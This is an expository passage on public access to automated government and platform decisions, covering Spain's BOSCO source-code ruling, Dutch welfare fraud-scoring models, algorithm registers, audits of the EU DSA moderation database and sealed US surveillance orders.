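HMCTS also had too many roles. It supplied the data, wrote the conditions and decided whether Courtsdesk had broken them, while Courtsdesk was publishing figures on HMCTS's failures. There is no evidence that HMCTS acted out of revenge, and exposing people's addresses is a legitimate concern, but an outsider could not rule revenge out. The judge-led panel is a clear improvement. For automated benefit decisions, an independent body should grant access and decide when to end it, since the department will often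 be the subject of the research.

Deletion was a poor remedy for the breach that prompted it, because it would not have recovered anything the AI company had received. It would also have destroyed the links between hearings, along with a searchable record of 261,525 cases with reporting restrictions, which reporters need in order to avoid breaking the law. HMCTS could have paused the supply of new data and had someone inspect the contractor's systems first.

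A better argument for deleting old records is that a permanent database of magistrates' cases would keep listing people once fined for littering, although British law lets many offenders treat minor convictions as spent after a time. The National Archives, which licenses bulk use of published judgments, refused one application for a tool that would give yes-or-no answers from them. It thought the tool might undermine the law on rehabilitation. It was also concerned that the tool would make mistakes and that a "no" would mean little because the collection was incomplete.

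Six months is still too short to follow many prosecutions to the end or to compare one year with the next. A licence could require the holder to replace names with codes after a fixed period and keep the dates, offences and results for longer. Some people could still be identified from the details, but a landlord could no longer look up a tenant by name.

The ban on sharing data with language models is a blunt response to the incident. It should stop a reporter from pasting a list of defendants into a public chatbot, which is sensible. Depending on how HMCTS reads "sharing", it might also stop a licensee from using a model to find and remove victims' details. *Judge Dread?* points out that users can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, so the data need not go to another company. A condition limiting where the data may go and who may see it would protect people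 better than one based on the type of software.

Any such condition should also be in force before data sharing begins. For five years, Courtsdesk based its service on a trial agreement that had expired in the second year, and 39 news organisations came to rely on the service.

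## Benefit systems opened to outsiders in Spain and the Netherlands

Since 2017 the Spanish government has used a program called BOSCO to determine which households get a discount on their electricity bill. Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, asked for BOSCO's source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) in 2018 and won the right to see it in 2025. In the Netherlands, reporters examined software that scores people on welfare by how likely they seem to be breaking the rules.

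### A green flag or a red flag

A household that wants the discount applies to its electricity supplier. The supplier enters the details into BOSCO, which checks them against government records and reports whether the applicant meets the requirements. Spain's Tribunal Supremo (Supreme Court) compares the two possible results to a green flag and a red flag in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). The supplier has to follow the result. Spain's data protection agency decided in 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions and doesn't just look up information.

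The rules themselves are public. Most applicants qualify if their household income is below a limit, which is higher for larger households and in circumstances such as disability or domestic violence. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income.

The supplier sees only a flag, so it does not learn about a customer's finances or health. The judges thought this design was reasonable, but BOSCO does not give the applicant reasons for a refusal either. One retired widow complained to Civio after being refused. According to *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the European free-software group FSFE, she qualified because of her status even though her income was over the limit. Civio also found that BOSCO required large families to give a consent that the rules did not mention.

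Nobody knows how many people BOSCO has wrongly refused. Spain tightened its rules after a 2016 court ruling, and everyone with the discount had to reapply by the end of 2018. FSFE reports that about 1.5 million were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives 1.1 million out of 5.5 million. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* counts half a million refusals of people who might have been eligible. These gaps do not measure BOSCO's errors, because many eligible people may never have applied, and Civio also blamed the complicated procedure. To find an error rate, someone would have to check a sample of refusals by hand.

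### Two defeats in court

Civio asked the energy ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and code. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain. When Civio complained to the Transparency Council, which reviews such refusals, the ministry argued that a program was neither "contents" nor a "document" and so was not public information. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by copyright.

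Civio received a description of what BOSCO was supposed to do and a set of test cases, which listed situations an applicant might be in and how the program should respond. In December 2021 a judge ruled that this was enough, reasoning that a public body makes the decision, not the program, and that anyone who disagrees can prove that they meet the legal requirements. An appeal court agreed in April 2024.

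That reasoning works for an applicant who knows the rules and has the time to complain. Most people who see a red flag will probably assume the computer is right. A specification is also only the ministry's account of what the program should do. Without the code, an outsider can tell if the specification leaves out widows, but not if a programmer left them out by accident.

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Transparency Council had changed its mind about access to algorithms and no longer opposed Civio. The judges heard the case in July 2025 and ruled for Civio in September.

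### Copyright, security and personal data

Civio had argued that BOSCO's code had no copyright because Spanish law gives none to legislation or official decisions, and the code in effect translates the law into a programming language. The judges rejected this and treated BOSCO as an ordinary computer program, a classification Civio accepted at the hearing. But they held that copyright does not automatically block access. Copyright exists mainly to reward authors and help them recover their costs, and those purposes carry much less weight when the state writes a program to perform a public duty. A company that sells the same software to many cities would have a better argument for withholding its code.

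The judges suggested that the ministry could prevent misuse through conditions, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality, but their order included none. Under a strict duty of confidentiality, Civio might find a mistake and be unable to show anyone the faulty line, the same problem that defence experts had with Dräger's breath-testing software. A ban on reusing the program would protect the copyright just as well and leave Civio free to publish its findings.

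The security objection was more serious because BOSCO is connected to databases that record people's income, disabilities and experience of domestic violence. Two government experts warned that an attacker could search the code for an unknown flaw and use it to get into those databases. One expert also suggested that someone might mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers, which Civio found especially unconvincing.

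The Supreme Court could not re-examine the lower courts' findings of fact, so it accepted that disclosure carried some risk. However, the National Cryptologic Centre, which wrote one of the reports, had said that disclosing code makes the flaws in any program more serious. If a risk that applies to every program justified secrecy, nobody could obtain code from a public body. The lower courts had also failed to weigh the risk against the public's interest in seeing the code.

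The judges added that openness can improve security, since programmers take more care when they expect scrutiny and outsiders may find flaws early. They mentioned Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published. The comparison is imperfect, because a team that plans to publish its code can keep passwords out of it from the start, and nobody seems to have planned to publish BOSCO's. The ministry may need to test and repair the program before handing over the code, but that would justify a delay, not permanent secrecy.

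The personal data objection was easier to answer because the code contains no applicant's details. Civio could read all of it without learning anything about any applicant, so code of this kind avoids the re-identification risk that comes with decision records.

### One mistake, thousands of refusals

A programmer who writes the wrong condition for widows' pensions may harm every widow who applies until somebody notices, whereas a clerk who misreads a form harms one applicant. The judges called this a "multiplier effect" and thought it mattered more because applicants get no reasons from BOSCO, so they have trouble telling a mistaken refusal from a correct one. Spain also had no independent authority to check such programs. For these reasons, the judges held that Civio needed to see the code and that a description of how BOSCO works was not enough.

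Civio cannot find every cause of a wrong refusal by reading the code, because even a perfectly written program can refuse someone who qualifies if a tax record is out of date. Civio also cannot learn from the code how many people a mistake affected. The ministry would have to correct the rule and run past applications again to find out.

Civio won under Spain's freedom-of-information law, which covers government departments directly. Anyone can apply without giving a reason, so Civio did not have to tie its request to a court's work, as the BBC had to in England. The Spanish judges still counted Civio's role as a watchdog in its favour when they weighed the competing interests. They also described access to public information as a constitutional right. Some American lawyers do the same when they argue for access to algorithms, but Spain's parliament had already passed a law to put that right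 into practice.

### Waiting for the code

At the end of 2025, Civio still did not have the code, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. In August 2026, its page of case documents, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, listed nothing later than the judgment.

Delays like this are common in Spain. Civio counted 1,266 cases of public bodies failing to comply with transparency rulings between 2015 and March 2025. About three-quarters involved regional and local government. An applicant who wins may therefore have to go back to court, which few people can afford to do just to inspect a program out of public interest.

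The judgment has not ended arguments about other systems either. Galicia's regional government uses AI to match unemployed people with job offers, and Civio has asked a court there to order the release of the model. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the regional government and its transparency commission say disclosure would cost them their "return on investment" and cite unspecified security problems. The Supreme Court's reasoning about BOSCO seems to answer the security argument. The financial argument is harder to assess, because a job-matching model might have some commercial value, while a program that applies Spain's electricity discount has little.

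### Rotterdam's suspicion scores

Dutch authorities have been inconsistent about openness. According to FSFE, one of its volunteers asked the Dutch parliament for the code of an app that streams its debates and lost in court. But Rotterdam gave reporters a much more sensitive system.

Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city stopped using the model in 2021. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and published their tests in 2023. They also received, apparently by accident, the data the city had used to train it.

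The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, knowledge of Dutch, the length of a person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sport. Some inputs came from caseworkers' notes, which the city had reduced to whether a comment existed, so a compliment could count the same as a criticism. The model had learned from 12,707 past investigations. It combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, into one risk score, and the city investigated people with high scores.

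The reporters could have learned little from the source code alone, because no programmer had written the rules that produced the scores. They needed the trained model, which they tested by inventing recipients, changing one characteristic at a time and comparing the scores. They found that being female, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise the score.

Some groups might break the rules more often than others, so a higher score for one group does not by itself prove that the model was unfair. Rotterdam could not reliably measure how often each group broke the rules, because it knew the outcomes only for people it had investigated and its data did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. A single mother whose hours and childcare costs change every month has more chances to make a mistake on a form than a single man with no income, so a model trained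 on such data may give higher scores to people with complicated circumstances.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with a model called Smart Check, which would pick out new welfare applications for closer examination. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project in 2025. Smart Check used only 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of past addresses. The city left out gender, age and nationality, and chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score.

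The first version of the model still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. Removing nationality from the inputs had not removed the bias, because the remaining inputs can be related to nationality. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which greatly reduced the difference.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the adjusted model on real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it later that year.

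An observer who saw only the list of inputs would probably have approved of Smart Check and objected to Rotterdam's model. The problem with Smart Check became clear only when Amsterdam compared the model's results with what investigators found. Observers therefore need a description of the system from before launch and regular results for different groups afterwards. The city could run the analysis itself and supply the results, an approach Allard and colleagues proposed for court rulings.

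### Would people game a published system?

Authorities often say that people will cheat if they know how a system works. The Dutch state used a system called SyRI to combine government records and look for benefit and tax fraud, and kept the risk model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

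The objection makes little sense for BOSCO. Parliament and ministers published the conditions for the discount, and people are entitled to know them. Someone who reads the rules and finds that they qualify is using the system as intended. A person might lie about their income, but BOSCO checks it against official records. They could also work fewer hours to stay under the income limit, but the limit creates that incentive whether software or clerks make the decisions.

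Risk scores help an authority decide where to investigate, much as police decide where to patrol, but do not determine what anyone is owed. Some secrecy about them can therefore be reasonable. How much secrecy is reasonable depends on what the authority would reveal.

| Information | How someone could exploit it | How an authority could handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for receiving a benefit | By lying about facts, which officials can often check | Publish them in full |
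| Inputs that are hard to change, such as age or past addresses | Hardly at all | Publish them and their effect on the score |
| Inputs that are easy to change, such as the number of emails sent | By changing their behaviour | Publish that the model uses them, and consider removing them |
| The exact score that triggers an investigation | By trying to stay just below it | Show it to independent testers now and to the public later |

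Most of the inputs that made Rotterdam's model troubling were hard to exploit. A woman who learns that the model gives women higher scores cannot use that knowledge to avoid suspicion, though she could challenge the practice. Inputs that people can easily change may be poor evidence anyway. If recipients learned that emailing the city affected their score, honest people might stop asking questions, and a fraudster could stop too without losing anything.

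The objection that publishing details helps people avoid investigation is strongest for a model still in use that looks for a specific trick, such as a pattern of false invoices. An authority could let outside researchers test such a model in confidence and publish the details once it has been replaced. Rotterdam had already stopped using its model when the reporters published their results, so readers could not use the results to avoid an investigation. An authority can also choose some cases at random. People cannot learn to avoid random checks, and the checks would show how common rule-breaking is among people chosen without a model.

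Governments may still prefer secrecy for the whole system. A recent Spanish bill would have made the tax agency's algorithms more confidential, according to El Derecho's *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria*, but it lapsed because of the general election. A tax agency has a stronger reason for secrecy than BOSCO's ministry did, because it is trying to detect people who hide information.

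### Public registers of algorithms

Civio had to know that BOSCO existed before it could ask for the code. Civio and other groups now want Spain to create a compulsory national register of the automated systems that public bodies use. Listing a system in a register requires much less of an authority than releasing its code or model, and several governments have adopted registers.

| Register | Who is expected to use it | What an entry covers |
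|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public bodies at all levels, without a general legal duty | Purpose, legal basis, data used and human involvement |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Mainly central government departments, under government policy | Purpose, role in decisions, data used and risks |
| EU AI Act database | Providers of high-risk AI systems and public authorities that use them | Intended purpose, basic operation and, for authorities, summaries of impact assessments |

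The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022, after Amsterdam had started its own in 2020. When registration is voluntary, an outsider cannot tell whether a missing entry means that a city has no such system or that nobody has filled in the form.

Registers can be incomplete even when registration is compulsory. The UK government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use its standard. According to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025.

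The EU database is required by law, and the law's high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

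BOSCO might not appear in the EU database, because the AI Act does not aim to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, which is how the Supreme Court described BOSCO. Such programs can wrongly refuse thousands of people as easily as software that learns its rules from data. A national register should therefore include any software that makes or determines decisions about people, whether or not it counts as AI.

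Even a good entry for BOSCO would have left out what Civio most needed to know. It could have named the databases that the program checks and explained that people can complain, but it would not have shown that the program refused a widow who qualified, which facts it relied on or whether other widows were also refused. An entry for Smart Check could have listed all 15 inputs accurately without showing whom the model wrongly flagged in the trial.

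Authorities could make entries more useful by adding regular figures on refusals and reversals, and the dates of rule changes. A reporter would still need records of individual decisions to find out what went wrong in a particular case. Large online platforms already publish such records when they remove posts.

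## The EU database of platform moderation decisions

When a social network, online shop or app store in the European Union removes something a user has posted, it must give that user its reasons and send a copy to a public database. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened the database in September 2023, and platforms now add about 21 million entries a day. No other system publishes individual decisions on this scale, and software makes many of the decisions in the database.

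### From a removed post to a public entry

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, creates these duties in two articles. Article 17 covers every hosting service, meaning any business that stores what its users supply, including web hosts and cloud storage. A host that restricts content or an account must send the user a "statement of reasons" that describes the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or contract term that applies and why, any use of automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. The explanation must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the law gives no benchmark for this, so each company decides how much detail is enough.

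Article 24(5) applies only to online platforms, which store their users' content and spread it to the public. They must send each statement to the Commission's database without undue delay, after removing any personal data from it.

Suppose a woman in Lisbon posts a video about a miracle cure on 1 October. The next day, the platform's software flags it as a breach of the rules on health products and blocks it across the EU, without any employee watching it. The platform tells her what it has done and how to appeal. It also fills in the database's form, probably through an automatic connection that accepts up to 100 entries at a time. The database gives the entry its own number and web address, and anyone can find it from the following day. The entry shows that the platform blocked a video from 1 October under its own terms, and that software both found the video and made the decision. It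 also includes whatever explanation the platform supplied, but not the video, the woman's name or her options for appeal.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database leaves out those options because they matter only to the user. The missing video is a greater loss to observers. There are good reasons not to publish removed content, since some of it is illegal and anyone could find the author of a quoted post by pasting it into a search engine. But the database withholds the main piece of evidence in every case, whereas English judges who grant anonymity usually withhold a name and leave the evidence and reasons open.

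### What an entry contains

The form has 35 fields. The European Commission's *API and Schema* describes them all, and these are the main ones.

| Subject | What the platform enters | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal, blocking, demotion, an age limit, a label, stopped payments, or a suspended service or account | At least one |
| Ground | Illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms, with an explanation of up to 2,000 characters | Yes |
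| Facts | Free text of up to 5,000 characters | Yes |
| Category | One choice from a fixed list, such as scams or violence | Yes, but further categories and keywords are optional |
| Content | Its type and the date the user posted it | Yes, but its language is optional |
| Reach | The countries where the restriction applies and its start date | Yes |
| Source | A user's notice, a notice from an officially recognised "trusted flagger", another notification, or the platform's own initiative | Yes |
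| Automated detection | Yes or no | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated | Yes |

The database's two fields on automation are useful because software often finds a post that a person then judges. But no field identifies the program or its version. If a faulty update removed thousands of harmless posts, an observer could only guess at the cause from the dates.

Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), each entry is searchable for 180 days. Daily files with all the entries stay online for 540 days and then move to an offline archive, while a dashboard shows totals for the last five years. In practice, the files may stay online longer. According to the Commission's *Explore Data Overview*, downloads cover five years, and its download page still lists a file from September 2023. Researchers who study slow changes would be wise to keep their own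 copies.

### Billions of entries from a few services

In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3,804,771,378 entries over 180 days. They came from 367 platforms, which described 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

A few marketplaces account for most of the decisions in the database. Google Shopping alone reports dropping hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU DSA*, an unofficial monthly count. The overall figure for automation may therefore reflect how platforms handle product listings more than how they treat speech.

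Social media entries also come mostly from a few platforms. The eight largest social platforms filed 630 million entries in the second half of 2025, and Facebook, TikTok and Pinterest filed 83 percent of them. Pinterest filed about two entries for each of its monthly users in the EU, while X filed about one for every 300. X files entries only about illegal content, not about what it removes under its own rules, so its lower rate does not show that it is more lenient.

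The dashboard needs no technical skill, so a reporter can easily use it to find out how many videos TikTok removed last month. Comparing individual entries over two years takes some programming and a good deal of storage. The full set of daily files takes up about four terabytes, more than most laptops can hold. The Commission offers free software for working with these files.

### Comparing the database with the companies' own reports

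Platforms must also publish regular reports with totals of their moderation decisions. The reports and the database cover the same decisions, so outsiders can check one against the other.

The first large audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), covered all 353 million entries that the eight social platforms filed in the first 100 days. It found that X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but did not mark the corresponding decisions that way in the database.

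The auditors had to compare the figures by hand because each company used its own format. On 1 July 2025, the Commission introduced a standard, machine-readable template for the reports and changed the database's categories to match. The largest services published their first reports on the template in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025, and a second set in August. Smaller services' first full reporting period is calendar year 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), outsiders can now check the reports against the database at scale.

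Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did so for the February reports. Among other things, they compared two counts of how often each platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its terms. The two counts should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
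| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

If TikTok's report is right, nearly 90 million of its decisions are missing from the database for those six months. Entries were also often late. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the whole period was 31 days. TikTok's was nearly 18 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the day of the decision.

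The contradictions about automation remained. Facebook and Instagram still reported extensive automated moderation without marking any entries as fully automated. Pinterest claimed very high levels of full automation in its report, but nearly all its entries described content that people found and software helped to judge. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, yet dated the decisions to the same day as the posts. Most of those posts were synthetic media, such as deepfakes, which are hard to find by hand in such numbers.

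The Commission's figure of 43 percent therefore depends on what each company chooses to call "fully automated". It probably understates the true share for Facebook and Instagram, which contribute nothing to it. Anyone studying automated decisions has to use one of the database's least reliable fields.

The reports also have to state how well the companies' moderation software works. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9 percent for its software for user content, but a recall of only 0.15 percent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches. Both figures could be correct, because most posts break no rules and a program that flags almost nothing is nearly always right. YouTube may also have calculated recall in an unusual way, since it reported almost perfect recall for advertisements. If the template had required only accuracy, people outside the company would not have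 known to question the software's recall.

Trujillo and colleagues rated the quality of each platform's data from 1 to 5. X got the lowest possible score for its database entries and shared the highest score, 4.67, for its reports. They suspect that separate teams at X prepare the entries and the reports. Comparing a platform's entries with its reports gives a regulator precise questions to ask, such as where TikTok's missing 90 million decisions went. The comparison cannot show which source is correct, because the same company wrote both and both could be wrong.

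### Searching for signs of an election

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) used the database to examine whether platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament election of 6–9 June 2024. Several platforms had told the Commission that they had taken special measures, such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring. The study analysed 1.58 billion entries from the eight social platforms between March and October 2024, tracking the number of decisions each day and the time between a post and its removal. It compared the months before the election, the weeks from the election until Parliament elected the Commission's president on 18 July, and the months afterwards.

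Most platforms moderated more between the two votes, but the changes were small. The researchers also considered whether platforms had left election posts up at first and removed them later. They found no wave of autumn decisions about posts from June and July, which such delays would have produced.

They then examined eight sudden spikes and could link only one to the election. On 11 September, LinkedIn removed an unusual number of comments and labelled them election-related misinformation. The researchers estimated that the comments were removed about 45 days after they were posted, and dated them to mid-July, between the two votes. But 45 days before 11 September is 28 July, ten days after the second vote, so the label is better evidence of a link than the timing.

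Two others seemed unrelated to it. On Pinterest, a larger share of decisions than usual concerned graphic violence, and a YouTube spike on 30 September came from fraudulent advertisements. Most of the rest had labels too vague to interpret. On 21 July, for example, YouTube blocked many advertisements for "other restricted businesses". A shorter version of the same study, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), notes that YouTube's term can include services for government documents, which might have been related to an election, but the entries do not specify the type of business.

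The data also did not become much more informative after the database opened. The platforms used the broadest category, "scope of platform service", for an average of 42.68 percent of entries in the first 100 days of the study and 41.04 percent in the last 100. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields that the researchers examined. On one day, TikTok also filed about 12,000 entries in which the moderation date was earlier than the date the user published the post. These were only about 0.1 percent of its entries that day, but an automatic check of the dates would have caught them.

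The study shows that outsiders could not confirm what the platforms had told the Commission, even with more than a billion records. It does not prove that the platforms did nothing about the election, because extra staff might have made better decisions without making more of them, and the database does not measure their quality.

### Ten questions for 25 entries

These audits looked at entries in bulk. In *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, asked whether a single entry contains enough for a stranger to understand a decision. He argues that a good decision record lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. He derived ten questions from these uses and applied them first to the database's form and then to 25 real entries.

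Brandes put the 396 platforms listed in the database's filter in random order and took the first entry listed for 2 November 2026 from each until he had 25 entries. Two of them came from later that month because of a technical error. A language model graded the answers, and Brandes checked its grades.

| Question | Can the form hold an answer? | Full answers in 25 entries |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who claimed it? | Partly | 7 |
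| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 |
| What was the outcome, where does it apply and for how long? | Yes | 25 |
| What does the outcome not establish? | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for the outcome to hold? | No | 1 |
| Can someone work through the decision again? | No | 0 |
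| How can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

In 18 of the 25 entries, the free text did not explain why the item broke the rule, although the form has a required field for this. Most of the 18 repeated the rule or category, or described the review process. The best entry named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use. Under a stricter reading that Brandes considered while grading, only this entry fully explained how the rule applied.

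Some entries were plainly wrong. In one, the platform had typed "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In another, the platform admitted that its staff did not know when the user had posted the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the form would go through. In a third, the platform seemed to object that some content was not in German, while recording its language as German.

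The sample was only 25 of the more than 4.7 billion entries the database listed that November, and nobody else has repeated the grading. Some of the questions are also poorly suited to moderation. For example, a platform that rejects a holiday photo hardly needs to state what must stay true for the rejection to hold. The 18 missing explanations are more serious, because the DSA requires platforms to explain why the content broke the rule.

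Brandes also separates four things that people easily confuse: whether a record is complete, whether it is specific, whether it is true, and whether the decision it describes was good. A computer can check that every field contains something. The database's software does this, and the "VIDE" entry passed. Only a reader can judge whether the answers are specific enough to use. Checking whether the record is true requires outside evidence, such as a log that the decision-maker did not write. A complete, truthful record can still describe a bad decision, and it then helps someone find the mistake.

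### Why so many entries are vague

The usual explanation for vague entries is that companies disclose as little as they can, because a vague entry takes less work and gives critics less to use. Ranucci and colleagues think the form itself may also be part of the problem.

More than 99.8 percent of entries cite a platform's terms rather than a law. Most of the form's categories describe harms, such as violence or fraud, but a platform's terms also cover matters like who may open an account and how sellers must verify themselves. Breaches of these rules fit naturally only under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". That category's keywords include nudity and age limits, which overlap with other categories. Its name also describes any breach of a platform's terms, so a platform can choose it for any such breach without being strictly wrong.

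The researchers also had a language model sort 447 policy documents from 31 services into the form's categories. It used the catch-all more often than any other category, which suggests that platforms could do the same without meaning to hide anything. This evidence is weak, because the model's choices often differed from those of the one person who checked a sample. The overlap between the form's categories is easier to verify, since anyone can read the list.

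The July 2025 changes made some of this worse. They added categories for cyber violence and consumer information, but dropped the one for pornography and gave the "scope of platform service" category its present catch-all name. In September 2026 this catch-all was the most common category in the database. The changes also merged the separate keywords for misinformation, disinformation and foreign manipulation, which researchers studying an election might want to distinguish.

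Ranucci and colleagues suggest a compulsory field for the kind of rule, such as one about harm, commerce or eligibility, and extra options for each type of service. They would also make more of the optional fields compulsory. That would help only if someone checked the answers, since platforms can already put "VIDE" in a compulsory field.

### Fifty million reversals

The best public evidence that platforms make many mistakes comes from appeals. In the DSA's first two years of full application, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million, according to Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 further cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned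 the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they resolved.

These percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole. Most people never appeal, and they are more likely to do so when they think they are right. A platform may also restore a post because its rules have changed, or because that is easier than defending the removal. Even so, 50 million reversals are too many to dismiss as rare mistakes.

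The database can't show which decisions the platforms reversed, because the form has no field for the result of an appeal. If it did, an observer could compare reversals of fully automated decisions with those of human ones, or find a category in which most appeals succeed. Platforms could add the result later using the identifier each entry already has. The result would contain no personal data and would probably do more to expose bad decisions than longer explanations would.

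### Every decision briefly, or a few in full

Critics of the database argue that nobody can check a decision without seeing the content it was about, and for individual cases they are right. If the Lisbon video were listed as breaking the rules on health products, a reader could not tell whether the woman was selling a fake cure or warning people about one.

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, give the best defence of the database. They analysed 439 million entries from its first four months and found that platforms applied 99 percent of their decisions in the same way across the EU and its closest trading partners. Automated decisions were faster and more uniform, while human decisions took longer and more often applied to particular countries. Nobody could have learned this from a few cases, however detailed. They accept that the data has serious gaps, including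 in the language field, which is optional, but think that continuous access lets many more people take part in supervising platforms. The contradictions in X's data support this view, since outsiders found them within months. According to Tessa and colleagues, X's lack of transparency was one of the reasons the Commission opened formal proceedings against it in December 2023.

So the database is good for finding suspicious patterns but poor for finding out what caused them. To investigate causes, vetted researchers can use a separate route under the DSA to get internal data from the largest platforms, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. They must belong to a research institution, be able to keep the data secure and publish their results for free. This resembles the two levels of access that Allard and colleagues proposed for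 court rulings. Journalists without a research position can't use this route, and it covers research into broad risks to society, not complaints about individual removed posts.

An independent check of a small random sample would fill much of the gap. A sample of 1,000 decisions is enough to estimate an error rate to within about three percentage points, whether the platform made a million decisions or a billion. The largest platforms must already undergo an independent audit every year. The auditors could look at the removed posts, judge whether each decision was right and whether its public entry was accurate, and publish the results without the posts.

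The same arrangement would suit a benefits department. It could publish a short entry for every refusal, giving the reason, the software version and the result of any appeal. An independent checker would then read a random sample of the full files, including bank records, to find out how many of the claimants refused over undeclared savings actually had any. The department should not choose the sample, and it should publish its entries before it learns which cases the checker will read.

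## Secret court orders and proofs that can be checked later

A department that publishes a short entry about each decision cannot quietly reword that entry later, but it can still alter the file behind it. Outsiders who see the file a year later could not tell. However, some delays are justified, as when courts postpone publication because early release would defeat an order's purpose. American surveillance orders show how easily such a delay becomes permanent. They also led a group of computer scientists to design a way to check secret decisions.

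### Sealed until further order

Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, American police can ask a federal judge to order a phone or internet company to hand over a customer's emails, call records or location. The judge hears only from the police. The court usually seals the order, which keeps it off the public record, and often forbids the company to tell the customer. A suspect who learned of the order might flee or destroy evidence, so there is a good case for secrecy during the investigation.

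In practice the secrecy rarely ends. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, described the problem in *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (Smith, 2012). Between 1995 and 2007, magistrate judges in his division sealed 3,886 surveillance orders "until further order of the court", and 99.8 percent were still sealed in 2008. The court's own survey, in *In Re Sealing & Non-Disclosure of Pen/Trap/2703(D) Orders* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2008), found only nine that the public could read. Nobody had decided to keep the rest secret permanently, but nothing prompted a judge to review them after the investigations ended.

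Smith estimated that federal magistrate judges issued more than 30,000 secret surveillance orders in 2006, about thirty times the yearly caseload of the better-known Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Nobody had published a better estimate, but his is rough because he extrapolated to the whole country from the lowest sealing rate among three districts and the share of Houston orders that concerned surveillance.

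Secrecy also prevents appeals. The customer has the best reason to challenge an order but doesn't know about it. The company knows, but it recovers most of its costs and has little at stake. The police can appeal when a judge refuses them, but they might lose and set a precedent, so they usually prefer to wait for a different judge to come on duty. As a result, no federal appeals court ruled on the legal standard for tracking mobile phones until 2010, although by Smith's account magistrate judges were issuing tens of thousands of tracking orders a year.

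If the police track someone's phone under a secret court order but never charge them, that person may never find out. In a freedom-of-information case, the Justice Department had to identify prosecutions in which the police had tracked a phone without showing probable cause. It listed 255 over about seven years, during which judges had issued thousands of orders allowing such tracking. Smith inferred that the police had tracked far more law-abiding people than criminals, though some of the people never charged may have been guilty but hard to prosecute. Similarly, if a program marks someone's benefit claim for investigation without their knowledge, they can't contest it.

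### Who has to remember the deadline

Smith began sealing orders for only 180 days at a time, with extensions if the investigation was ongoing or there was another good reason. He also wanted every order to have a public cover sheet with basic facts, such as the requesting agency and the type of crime. Outsiders would then know that a sealed order existed and could ask for it when the seal expired.

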